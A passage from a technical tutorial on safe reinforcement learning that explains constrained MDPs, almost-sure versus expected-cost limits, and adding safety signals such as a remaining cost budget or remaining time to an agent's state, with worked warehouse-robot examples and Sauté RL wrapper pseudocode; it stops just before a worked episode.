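# Adding safety signals to a reinforcement-learning agent's state

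## Observations, constraints and added safety signals

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Where some behaviour is dangerous, engineers usually also limit how much harm the agent may do. An extra input about safety, added to the agent's ordinary sensor readings, can help it stay within that limit. The input might be how much more harm the limit allows, how far away the nearest hazard is, or how likely an accident has become. Researchers have tried such inputs on simulated pendulums, robot hands and cars, among other tasks.

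### State, policy and value

For example, a warehouse delivery robot starts at a dock and has to reach a shelf. The short route takes two moves and crosses a wet patch of floor, while the dry route takes four. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the one that reaches the shelf, which gives 10.

The state describes the situation fully enough to predict what comes next. Here it is the cell the robot stands in. An observation is what the sensors deliver, which is often less than the full state. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat observations as partial measurements from which a robot has to estimate physical quantities. A camera image can show an object's shape without revealing its mass or friction. The delivery robot's camera might show that a floor is shiny but not how slippery it is.

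If the current state holds everything from the past that matters for what follows, the problem has the Markov property. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook, explains that once one knows the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state and reward. In symbols,

$$P(s', r \mid h, a) = P(s', r \mid s, a),$$

where h is the whole history up to and including the current state s, a is the action, and s′ and r are the next state and the reward. A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. When the agent gets only observations, the process underneath may still be an MDP, but good decisions can then require a memory of earlier observations.

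A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ at every step. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the value of its successor s′:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big].$$

With γ = 0.9, the last cell before the shelf has value 10. One move further back the value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, then 6.2, then 4.58. From the dock, the wet route is therefore worth 8 and the dry route 4.58. These values don't account for slipping, and an agent that maximizes reward will cross the wet patch every time.

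### Two kinds of limit

A constrained MDP adds a safety cost c(s,a), a nonnegative number for unsafe behaviour that stays separate from the reward, and a safety budget d, the total cost allowed in an episode. Let the robot incur a cost of 1 whenever it drives onto the wet patch. The usual problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

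This is an expected-cost constraint, which limits the summed cost averaged over episodes. Many authors also discount the cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. It is popular partly because the summed cost has the same form as a value function, so one can weight the cost by a Lagrange multiplier λ and give the combined reward r − λc to an ordinary learning algorithm.

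An almost-sure constraint is stricter, because it has to hold in every episode, with probability one:

$$P_\pi\Big(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) = 1.$$

If the robot's budget is 0.5 per trip, the expected-cost constraint lets it toss a coin at the dock and take the wet way half the time. The average cost is then 0.5, which meets the limit, and the average value is 6.29. The almost-sure constraint rules out that policy because half the trips cost 1, so the robot must always take the dry way, for a value of 4.58. Any policy that meets the almost-sure limit also meets the average one, but a policy can meet the average limit while incurring twice its budget in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar on a simulated double pendulum. Algorithms with an average limit learned to favour the task from some starting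 positions and safety from others, so the mean cost was acceptable while individual episodes varied widely.

The right limit depends on the application. Sootla and colleagues note that meeting a limit with probability 0.99 may not be enough for landing a plane, but grant that requiring certainty can be too strict in other applications. A chance constraint is a middle ground that caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Because that probability is hard to work with directly, some researchers instead cap the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues explain that this number is never smaller than the probability, so capping it errs on the side of caution.

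The two kinds of limit also differ in how much the agent needs to remember. Suppose an episode is now a shift of ten parcels, with an almost-sure budget of 3. The robot may cross the wet patch three times and must then go round. It may stand in the same cell before the second trip and before the ninth, yet the right action can differ depending on how many crossings it has left.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, used a small example to prove that a policy that depends only on the current state can fall short of the best one. Going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. The best plan is to go left as often as the damage limit allows and then go right. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because any fixed nonzero chance of going left will exceed the limit in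 some episodes. The only safe policy of that type always goes right and earns the least. Under an expected-cost constraint, policies that depend only on the current state can do as well as any other if they may randomize.

### Where the added signals come from

State augmentation adds variables to the agent's state or observation. If s is the original state and z the added variable, the agent faces an augmented MDP with states (s, z), and its policy becomes π(a|s,z). The pair (s, z) must also satisfy the Markov property, and whether it does depends on how z changes from step to step.

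The safety signals in the literature fall into three groups, which differ in what they describe and in the prior knowledge they demand.

**Records of past cost.** The main example is the safety state, the part of the budget still unspent. It starts at z₀ = d and, without discounting, follows

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t,a_t).$$

The designer supplies the number d and a cost function, or at least a cost reading after every step, but doesn't need a map of the warehouse. Another advantage, which Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, is that the update rule is known and deterministic, so the learner has nothing new to estimate about its surroundings. However, z reflects only costs already incurred, so a robot with three units left receives z = 3 both at the edge of the wet patch and at the far end of the hall.

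Some added signals indicate future danger, such as distance to a hazard, time to collision and predicted risk. The distance is calculated from the hazard's position, which a map or sensor must provide, using a formula the designer writes. Time to collision also requires the closing speed. Predicted risk can come from earlier experience, but the designer must then at least be able to recognize an unsafe event after it has happened.

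Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, derived safety signals from both a formula and experience. They began with a grid world in which an agent must cross an island without entering the water, and trained it on four layouts of the map. The agent received an image of the whole grid, and one version also received its Manhattan distance (the number of steps along rows and columns) to the nearest water cell. Without the distance, the agent came to give every cell a low value and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit ended the episode. With the distance, it gave low values to cells one step from water and high values to cells three steps away, and it learned to reach the goal.

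The image already showed where the water was, so the agent could in principle have worked out the distance itself. The benefit of supplying the distance was that the network did not have to learn to extract it from pixels at a stage of training when early penalties were pushing the agent towards excessive caution. The evidence for this comes from one toy problem. For tasks with no formula for such a distance, Mani and colleagues train a steps-to-cost model, a network trained on the agent's own past episodes to predict how many steps separate a state from an unsafe one.

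**Multipliers and cost quantiles.** A Lagrange multiplier or a quantile of the cost distribution can also serve as an input. These values reflect how heavily the optimization weighs safety, and only indirectly the robot's current situation. The multiplier rises when recent cost has exceeded the limit and falls when cost is below it, so computing it requires a known limit, a cost signal and a running record of the agent's performance. A quantile is used when the constraint is on conditional value at risk, the mean cost of the worst share of episodes. The designer picks the share, and the optimizer searches for the corresponding cost threshold ν.

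Some designs do not fit neatly into one group. In the design of Chow and colleagues (2017), which Sootla and colleagues compare with their own, the added variable is updated like a remaining budget but starts at ν instead of d. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2021) add the multiplier to the state. Sootla and colleagues consider neither variable a very intuitive indicator of danger during an episode. They were promoting a rival design, but their criticism of the multiplier seems fair because the multiplier changes only once per block of steps, so within a block it cannot reflect that the robot has just come close to something.

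### Inputs, rewards and shields

An added input changes what the agent's decisions can depend on, but it does not by itself penalize or forbid anything. If the delivery robot is given its remaining budget z and the rewards stay the same, the wet way is still worth 8 against 4.58 whether z is 3, 0 or −5, so the best policy ignores z.

Sootla and colleagues tested this on the double pendulum by keeping the budget input but removing the penalty for exceeding the budget. The results resembled those of the plain algorithm, which has no safety mechanism. In the island experiment, too, entering the water brought a negative reward and ended the episode for both versions of the agent. The distance helped the agent anticipate that penalty.

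Reward reshaping changes the objective so that maximizing it also enforces the constraint. It can be done without adding safety signals to the state, for example by subtracting λc from the reward at every step, but the two techniques often work best together. Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason. In the standard method, the multiplier λ changes during learning, and each change alters the reward and therefore all the value functions, which makes it harder to prove good bounds on the learner's mistakes. They instead add the accumulated violation to the state and make the penalty depend on it, so the reward function on the augmented state stays fixed. For problems with finitely many states and actions, their algorithm keeps both the total violation and the reward lost relative to the best permitted policy to roughly the square root of the number of steps. Earlier methods for the same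 broad class of problems either had weaker guarantees or required computations that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

A shield limits which actions the agent can take. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The user sets a risk threshold, which in the paper's code example is 5% with a horizon of 15 steps. A pre-shield removes every action above the threshold before the agent chooses. If no action passes, it allows the least risky ones. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then substitutes a safe action if the choice was too risky.

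A shield requires someone to model the safety-relevant part of the environment in a formal language, including its transition probabilities. Its guarantee holds in the real environment only to the extent that the model fits. Bista warns that when a filter replaces an action, the learner must record the action the robot executed; otherwise it attributes the outcome to an action that never took place.

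The policy could instead receive the same risk figure as an input. The robot would then receive "30% risk" along with its position and could still drive on. A shield with a 5% threshold would block that action unless every alternative was at least as risky.

### From fuel limits to safe learning

The idea of turning a constraint into a state variable comes from control theory, where the scarce resource was originally fuel or energy. Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints*, studied a linear system that has to reach a target despite unknown disturbances. The control signal u had a bound at each instant, reflecting what the device can physically do, and a second bound on its total use over time:

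$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \lVert u(t)\rVert_{R(t)}^2 \, dt \le k(t_0).$$

The weighted norm measures how fast the control draws on the resource, and k(t₀) is the initial reserve. Daryin and Kurzhanski made the reserve a state variable that runs down at the rate

$$\dot{k}(t) = -\lVert u(t)\rVert_{R(t)}^2.$$

The limit on the whole integral then becomes a condition that one can check at any moment, k(t) ≥ 0, and the control strategy takes k as an input along with time and position. Versions of the problem without disturbances go back to work by Krasovski and others in 1965.

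Daryin and Kurzhanski worked in an easier setting than a reinforcement-learning agent faces. They knew the equations of motion and the bounds on the disturbance, and their strategy had to succeed against every disturbance within those bounds, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn the dynamics from experience. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott tracked accumulated cost in decision problems with risk criteria, which Castellano and colleagues acknowledge as a precedent for their 2021 damage budget. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues, who cite Daryin and Kurzhanski as their starting point, brought the remaining budget to standard deep-learning algorithms. Castellano's and Sootla's groups both aimed at almost-sure limits. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) used the same safety state and argued that its use under average limits also deserved attention.

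## Deciding whether the agent lacks safety information

Every added input gives the learner more situations to tell apart, so a designer should first check that the agent lacks information it needs. The designer can look for two moments that appear identical to the agent but need different actions. If the proposed signal takes different values at those two moments, adding it can improve the best achievable policy. If no such pair exists, the signal can at most make learning easier.

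Whether the agent lacks safety information depends on the objective as well as the sensors. For example, the number of crossings a delivery robot has left matters only if the designer limits crossings, and then only under some kinds of limit.

### Signals that repeat the current state

Suppose the signal is a fixed function of the current state, z = f(s). The delivery robot's distance to the wet patch is one, provided the state includes the robot's cell and the patch never moves. Each state then comes with a single value of z, and any policy π(a|s,z) in the augmented MDP has an exact twin in the original:

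$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \pi\big(a \mid s, f(s)\big).$$

The twin policy takes the same actions with the same probabilities, so it gets the same reward and cost. The two problems are therefore equivalent, and any gain from adding the signal must come from easier learning. The island experiment by Mani and colleagues is an example, since the image already showed the water.

Such a gain can still be large. In a corridor with a hazard at position 5, for example, danger might fall as the agent's distance from the hazard, |x − 5|, increases. A linear model can't represent this from the agent's position x alone, because danger rises as x approaches 5 and falls beyond it. Given |x − 5| as an input, the model needs one weight. A larger network could learn the same shape from x with enough data, so the benefit may shrink with a larger network or longer training.

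The equivalence fails if the state lacks something that f uses. If the wet patch moves between shifts and the camera can't show where it is, the distance gives the robot new information.

### Signals that record past cost

An agent's state usually contains nothing about the cost it has already incurred, so a record of that cost adds information. The augmented problem remains an MDP if the next value of the record depends only on the current state, action and record, which one can write as z′ = ψ(s,z,a). Yu and colleagues use this to split the transition into two factors:

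$$P(s', z' \mid s, z, a) = \mathbb{1}\{\psi(s,z,a) = z'\}\; P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the record z follows a known update rule. For the remaining budget, the rule subtracts the latest cost. The other factor is the original dynamics, which z doesn't affect. If the cost is random, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) replaces the indicator with the probability of each possible cost. The record then changes randomly, but the pair (s, z) is still Markov.

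Many natural-looking records fail this condition. Updating the mean cost of the last ten steps requires the cost from ten steps ago, which neither the state nor the mean contains. Storing all ten costs would fix that. Updating the mean cost since the start of the episode also requires the step number t, because the update is z′ = (tz + c)/(t + 1). A decaying sum, z′ = βz + c with β below 1, can be updated from its current value and the new cost c alone.

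Under a strict cost limit, an agent that knows the state and step number needs only the accumulated cost as extra information to act optimally. McMahan and Zhu study constraints that require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every step of every episode. If costs are nonnegative, this is the same as an almost-sure constraint on the final total, because the total can't come back down after exceeding the budget. They prove that ignoring the accumulated cost can make a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. They also prove that there is always an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the state, the step number and the accumulated cost, so the agent doesn't need to remember the order in which the costs arrived.

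The added record can make the problem much larger. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy is NP-complete even with a single state and two actions, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. The problem is hard because it includes the knapsack problem: each step offers an item, with the reward as its value, the cost as its weight, and the budget as the bag's capacity. This difficulty disappears when costs take few distinct values. For the delivery robot, which has a cost of 0 or 1 per step and a budget of 3, z takes only four values as long as the robot stays within budget.

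Knowing z doesn't help the robot predict the next cell or the ordinary reward. The original state can have the Markov property and still lack information the robot needs to choose its actions, because the limit covers the whole episode.

### The same junction under two limits

Suppose two aisles of the warehouse meet at a junction, and a dispatcher sends the robot down each equally often. The robot has a safety budget of 10, of which one aisle uses 2 and the other uses 8. From the junction, a short exit uses 6 and gives a reward of 10, while a long exit uses 1 and gives a reward of 5. The robot's state at the junction is the same whichever aisle it took. We call a policy blind if it doesn't receive the remaining budget.

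Under an almost-sure constraint, the short exit is safe after the aisle that leaves 8 units of the budget, where total use comes to 8, and unsafe after the aisle that leaves 2, where it comes to 14. A policy that doesn't receive the remaining budget must always take the long exit, which earns 5, because if it ever took the short exit, it would sometimes do so after the second aisle. A policy that receives the remaining budget takes the short exit with 8 units left and the long exit with 2 left. It earns 10 and 5 equally often, or 7.5 on average.

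Under an expected-cost constraint, let p be the probability that the blind policy goes short. The aisles cost 5 on average, so the constraint is

$$5 + 6p + 1\,(1-p) = 6 + 5p \le 10,$$

which allows p = 0.8. The average reward is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. A policy that receives the budget can choose one probability after the cheap aisle and another after the expensive one, but the average reward and the average cost both depend only on the mean of the two. It can't earn more than 9 either.

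The blind policy exceeds 10 whenever it goes short after the expensive aisle, which happens in 40% of episodes. With the budget input, the agent could instead go short every time after the cheap aisle and 60% of the time after the expensive one. This would keep the average reward and average cost the same but reduce overruns to 30% of episodes. The expected-cost problem doesn't favour either policy, so a designer who wants fewer overruns has to include that in the objective.

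Randomizing also matters here. At the junction, a deterministic blind policy must either always take the short route or always take the long one. Always taking the short route has an average cost of 11, so the policy has to take the long one.

| Limit and type of policy | Best reward, blind | Best reward with budget input |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure | 5 | 7.5 |
| Expected cost, randomized | 9 | 9 |
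| Expected cost, deterministic | 5 | 7.5 |

*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) analyzes randomized policies because deterministic ones can miss some of the best trade-offs between objectives. An engineer who trains a randomized policy but deploys only its most likely action moves from the second row of the table to the third. In this example, the blind robot would then always go short and break its limit.

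### Do average limits need the budget?

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* claims that the safety state is "often crucial" under average limits as well. Its motivating example resembles the junction. A robot must cross a hazardous region where two paths intersect. Each path stays within the budget, but switching paths at the crossing can exceed it, so the robot needs to know which way it came. The example is convincing when the limit applies to every episode. Under an average limit, episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it, and the junction example shows that a blind policy may perform just as well.

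The junction result is an instance of a theorem by Derman and Strauch. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg, Mandava and Shiryaev, 2020) restates the theorem and extends it to continuous time. For any fixed distribution of starting states and any policy, even one that relies on history, there is a randomized policy that uses only the current state and the step number and matches the original policy's probability for every state-action pair at every step. This new policy averages the original policy's action probabilities over all the histories that lead to the same state at the same step. At the junction, averaging 100% and 60% gives 80%.

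The averaged policy has the same expected reward and expected cost as the original because these are sums over steps, and each term depends only on those probabilities. The chance of an overrun could still rise from 30% to 40% because it depends on how costs combine within an episode, which averaging doesn't preserve.

With discounting over an unlimited horizon, even the step number becomes unnecessary. Altman established this in 1994 in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, with a proof that works through occupation measures. For a finite problem, the occupation measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

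$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The expected discounted reward is the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and the cost has the same form, so finding the best ρ is a linear program. Setting π(a|s) proportional to ρ(s,a) then gives a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step. This policy reproduces ρ and therefore has the same reward and cost. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* adds that a problem with M constraints needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would use. The junction has one constraint, and its best blind policy mixes two actions in one place.

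This sufficiency result holds only if the agent observes the full state and is allowed to randomize, the starting distribution stays fixed, and at least one policy satisfies the limit. If the starting distribution changes so that the dispatcher uses the expensive aisle 70% of the time, the blind 80% policy costs 11.2 on average and breaks its limit. A policy that takes the short route only when the remaining budget covers it stays within budget regardless of how often the dispatcher uses each aisle.

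The result also assumes an infinite horizon and a common discount factor for reward and cost. In a finite episode, the best policy can change from step to step. With unequal discount factors, the trade-off between reward and cost shifts over time. If the discount factor is 0.9 for reward and 0.99 for cost, for example, the weight of cost relative to reward grows by 10% at every step and is about 2.6 times as large after ten steps. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that for sums of differently discounted rewards, there may be no stationary policy that is even nearly optimal. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that in the constrained case, a best policy can depend on the step number at first and become stationary from some step onwards. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, reduce such problems to ordinary discounted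 ones by adding the step number to the state.

In both exceptions, the agent lacks a clock, and it doesn't need to know the remaining budget. Long-run average reward is a harder case. Yu and colleagues note that a constrained problem of that kind may have no optimal stationary policy, so they have to assume that one exists.

Sootla and colleagues doubted whether a policy of the form π(a|s) is enough in a constrained MDP, because it wasn't clear what would replace the Bellman equation. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that this difficulty is real. Under a limit on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan must be optimal. The best action in one state can depend on how much cost the agent would have incurred on branches it didn't take. Altman's proof avoids this problem because the linear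 program optimizes over all branches at once.

Both safety-state papers allow separate discount factors for reward and cost, and *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* also uses a finite horizon, so Altman's theorem doesn't strictly cover their setting. The older theorem does if the step number is an input. The finite-horizon paper also cites control theory in which the optimal policy depends on z, but that doesn't rule out an equally good policy without z. The claim is therefore too strong as a statement about the best achievable reward under an average limit when the problem is fully observed and policies can be randomized.

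It may still be right about learning. The theorems guarantee that a good blind policy exists, but not that gradient training will find it. In the paper's experiments, agents with the safety state trained more steadily under average limits. The paper's explanation is that costs were rare and that, without z, the algorithm detected a violation only after the episode had ended.

### Remaining time as an input

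If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, two visits to the same state can call for different actions because one comes later. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) add the remaining time to the agent's input. The remaining time is a simple record, updated by z′ = z − 1, so it fits the factored transition. If the limit never varies, elapsed time works equally well.

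In one of their test problems, a car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and earns 1 if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. If the car otherwise stays where it is and rewards are not discounted, one extra step can change the best action at the same position. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%. With two steps left, it should wait first and then overtake if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking first.

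Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a deep-learning algorithm, with and without the remaining time as an input. The agent that received this input adjusted its risk-taking to the time left, while the other settled on a worse mixture of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random seed.

Leaving out the clock can also harm learning when the best policy doesn't need one. In a small grid world with episodes of three steps, each move gives a reward of -1 and the two goals give rewards of 50 and 20. The best policy walks to the nearest goal if it is close enough and otherwise stays put, which the agent can decide from its position alone. But the agent without a clock learned to walk towards goals it couldn't reach. Its update estimates the value of a cell from the value of the next cell, and cells near a goal have high values. Since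 the agent couldn't distinguish a neighbouring cell with two steps left from the same cell with none, the high values spread to cells that were too far away. A missing budget input might disturb training under an average limit in a similar way. This would fit the experiments with the safety state, but nobody has shown that it is the mechanism.

Pardo and colleagues found that the time input improved PPO's performance and stability on 19 simulated control tasks, by an amount that varied by task. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent without the time input often did as well at first and then levelled off. On some tasks, a better agent survives longer and so reaches the time limit more often, which makes the returns from similar states inconsistent. Without discounting, the agent that lacked the time input often diverged badly.

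The agent may use the remaining time in ways the designer dislikes. On a one-legged hopping task, it learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode to gain distance, since falling after the last step did not reduce its reward. If a robot has to keep working after the limit, remaining time is the wrong input. Pardo and colleagues recommend instead that the learning update treat a timeout as an interruption and include the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped. A hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

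### Signals under partial observation

If an agent's sensors miss part of the state, an added signal can recover some of the missing information and still leave the problem non-Markovian. Tao, White and Machado (2022) illustrate this in *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs* with a fishing boat that moves among three locations and collects lobsters from pots at two of them. An emptied pot refills after a random delay, and the boat can observe a pot only when it is at that pot's location. Tao and colleagues tried three added inputs: a decaying trace of past observations, an estimated probability for each hidden state, and the predicted likelihood that a pot will have refilled by the time the boat arrives.

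All three led to similar policies and to higher returns than the observations alone. With them, the boat emptied one pot and moved on to the other when the inputs favoured it, whereas without them it moved back and forth between the middle location and one of the pots. However, no input showed whether a distant pot was full. A trace also compresses a whole history into a few numbers, so histories with different implications can produce the same trace.

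An exact probability distribution over the hidden states would restore the Markov property, because it keeps everything the history implies about them. Computing it requires the transition and sensor probabilities. Tao and colleagues approximated it on two harder navigation problems, one of which penalizes the agent for collecting bad rocks, which it can identify only with a noisy sensor. Over 30 runs per problem, their agent learned faster and reached higher returns than one with a recurrent network, which has to learn its own memory. Only the first agent had a model of the environment, so the comparison was unequal, but it gives an idea of how much such knowledge helps.

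A budget input can also help under an average limit when the agent can't observe every hazard, because past cost can be evidence of a hidden one. In the junction example, a leak the sensors can't detect might affect both the high-cost aisle and the short exit. The short exit would then cost 10 after the high-cost aisle and 2 after the low-cost one, which still averages 6. A policy without the budget input would still earn 9. A policy with it could always take the short exit after the low-cost aisle and take it 78% of the time after the high-cost one. It would meet the same average limit and earn about 9.4.

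Designers can use recorded data to check whether an agent's observations lack information. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a two-stage test. A random forest, a standard prediction method, first predicts what it can from the current observation and action. A linear regression then checks whether earlier observations help predict the remaining errors. If they do, the current observation lacks useful information that the earlier ones contain.

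*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, 2024) compares two estimates of the same value function. One relies on the estimated value of the next observation, and the other uses the full sequence of rewards that followed. The difference between them is zero in every MDP and almost always nonzero in a broad class of partially observable problems.

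Neither test would flag the original junction if the designer used only the robot's positions and ordinary rewards as test data. The aisle does not affect where the robot goes next or what it earns there, although the blind robot loses a third of its achievable reward under the almost-sure limit. The test data must also include the consequence of breaking the limit. Suppose an overrun subtracts 20 points of reward and the robot always goes short. Calculated from the full rewards, the cheap aisle is worth 10 and the expensive one −10. An estimate based on the next observation gives both aisles the junction's average value of 0, and this difference shows that the observation lacks relevant information.

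### Signals from a network still in training

*Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (2022) describes a task in which an agent gathers warmth in a sunny spot while avoiding a recurring cold wind. The agent gains half a unit of heat per step and earns a point at six units, which takes twelve steps, but one gust removes all its heat. It observes its location, its heat and whether the wind is blowing now, but not when the next gust will come. A second agent learns to predict the wind and turns its predictions into a signal for the first. Such a signal can supply the missing timing, but if the second agent is still learning, the signal's meaning changes while the first agent learns to use it.

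The same thing happens when a single agent receives the output of its own danger network. After k training updates, the signal is

$$z = f_{\theta_k}(s),$$

where θₖ stands for the network's current weights. For any one k, and if the network reads only the current state, this is a fixed function of the state and adds no information. Over the course of training, however, the same state produces different values and the same value comes to stand for different levels of danger. The learner faces a non-stationary input. Adding the weights to the state would restore the Markov property in principle, but a network can have millions of them.

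A steps-to-cost model might at first output 3 for every cell of the warehouse. Because a 3 usually wouldn't be followed by an accident, the policy would learn to ignore it. When the model later outputs 3 only beside the wet patch, the policy has to unlearn this, and the agent may have accidents in the meantime. Better prediction alone wouldn't keep the outputs stable, because the number of steps before an accident also depends on how the agent behaves. As the policy becomes safer, the correct output for the same cell rises.

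An algorithm that trains on stored experience has another problem because its saved values of z come from older versions of the network. It can avoid this by saving the states and recomputing z from the current weights. Freezing the network before policy training begins would stop z from changing for a given state, but the network's predictions would then reflect only the accidents recorded before then, under a policy the agent no longer follows.

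## Adding the remaining safety budget

The remaining safety budget follows a fixed formula, so unlike the output of a danger network, it keeps the same meaning throughout training. Sauté RL, by Sootla and colleagues, uses this budget to enforce almost-sure constraints. It changes the environment but not the learning algorithm. The agent receives the remaining budget as an extra input, and if the agent exceeds the budget, a fixed penalty replaces its usual reward.

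### Turning the cost limit into a state variable

Suppose safety costs carry a discount factor γ, so that the limit is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \le d,$$

where c_t is short for c(s_t, a_t). Since costs are never negative, the agent meets the limit exactly when its running total is at most d at every step, which it can check during the episode.

The budget left before step t, and its update, are

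$$w_t = d - \sum_{m=0}^{t-1}\gamma^m c_m, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma^t c_t.$$

The update contains γ^t, so computing the next value takes the step number as well as w. Sootla and colleagues get rid of the step number by tracking z_t = w_t/γ^t instead:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_t - \gamma^t c_t}{\gamma^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The next z depends only on the current z, state and action, so the pair (s, z) has the Markov property. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so z drops below zero exactly when the agent exceeds its budget.

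With γ = 1, this is subtraction. With γ below 1, z expresses the remaining budget in the units of the current step. If d = 10 and γ = 0.9, a first cost of 1 leaves z at (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10. The agent has used a tenth of its budget, but every cost from now on counts 10% less, so it can still incur as much cost as it could at the start.

### Penalizing an overrun

Sootla and colleagues describe the task by a cost to minimize, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Let g(s,a) be this task cost, and let c remain the safety cost. (The paper writes l for the safety cost, so its update reads z′ = (z − l)/γ.) To rule out overruns altogether, the task cost would have to become infinite once z is negative. No algorithm can train on infinite values, so they substitute a constant n:

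$$g_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} g(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ n & \text{if } z < 0.\end{cases}$$

Their main theorem covers this finite version. For every finite n, the augmented MDP satisfies a Bellman equation,

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \min_a \Big( g_n(s,z,a) + \gamma_g\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_n^*(s',z')\big] \Big),$$

where γ_g is the discount factor for the task. An optimal policy then needs only s and z, and any algorithm that learns a value function can work on the augmented problem. The theorem also states that as n grows, the optimal values V*_n rise steadily towards the optimal value of the problem with an infinite penalty.

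The proof assumes that the action set is compact and that transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. The reshaped cost must be bounded, nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, meaning that it may jump but must take the lower value at the jump. So z = 0 has to count as safe, and n must be at least the task cost there. If z = 0 counted as unsafe, there might be no best policy, because an agent could always do slightly better by leaving slightly less of its budget unspent.

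By a further theorem, if the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy whose expected cost is finite, that policy is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. Any positive probability of an overrun would make the expected cost infinite, so a policy with finite expected cost overruns with probability zero. For such policies the reshaped cost equals the original task cost, so the best policy for one problem is also the best for the other. If no policy can stay within the budget, every policy has infinite expected cost and the theorem doesn't apply.

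The guarantee holds only for an infinite penalty, but training uses a finite penalty of n per step. Suppose a shortcut lowers the total task cost by 5, but with probability 0.001 it causes an overrun ten steps before the end of the episode. The expected penalty is about 0.001 × 10 × n, or 0.01n. With n = 200, the expected penalty is 2, which is less than the 5 saved, so the optimal policy for the finite problem takes the shortcut and breaks the limit once in a thousand episodes. The optimal policy avoids the shortcut only when n is above roughly 500. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings a policy for large n may be a poor approximation to the almost-surely safe one.

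The penalty also stays at n per step whether the agent has exceeded the budget by 1 or by 100, so after an overrun the objective does not discourage further damage. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) also adds a running total to the state, but it constrains the expected amount by which an episode exceeds the budget, so larger overruns count for more.

### The environment wrapper

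In code, Sauté RL is a wrapper that sits between the agent and the environment and overrides two functions. The only non-obvious step is dividing costs by d, so that z starts at 1 whatever the budget.

```
reset():
    s ← environment.reset()
    z ← 1
    return (s, z)

step(a):
    s, r, c, done ← environment.step(a)
    z ← (z − c/d) / γ
    if z < 0:
        r ← −n
    return (s, z), r, c, done
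```

The wrapper passes the safety cost through so the designer can log it. For evaluation, the designer should also log the original reward, because the reshaped reward mixes task performance with penalties. If the budget is zero, the division fails, so the wrapper needs to use the unnormalized z.

Here is an episode with d = 20, γ = 1 and safety costs of 0, 4, 0, 10 and 8:

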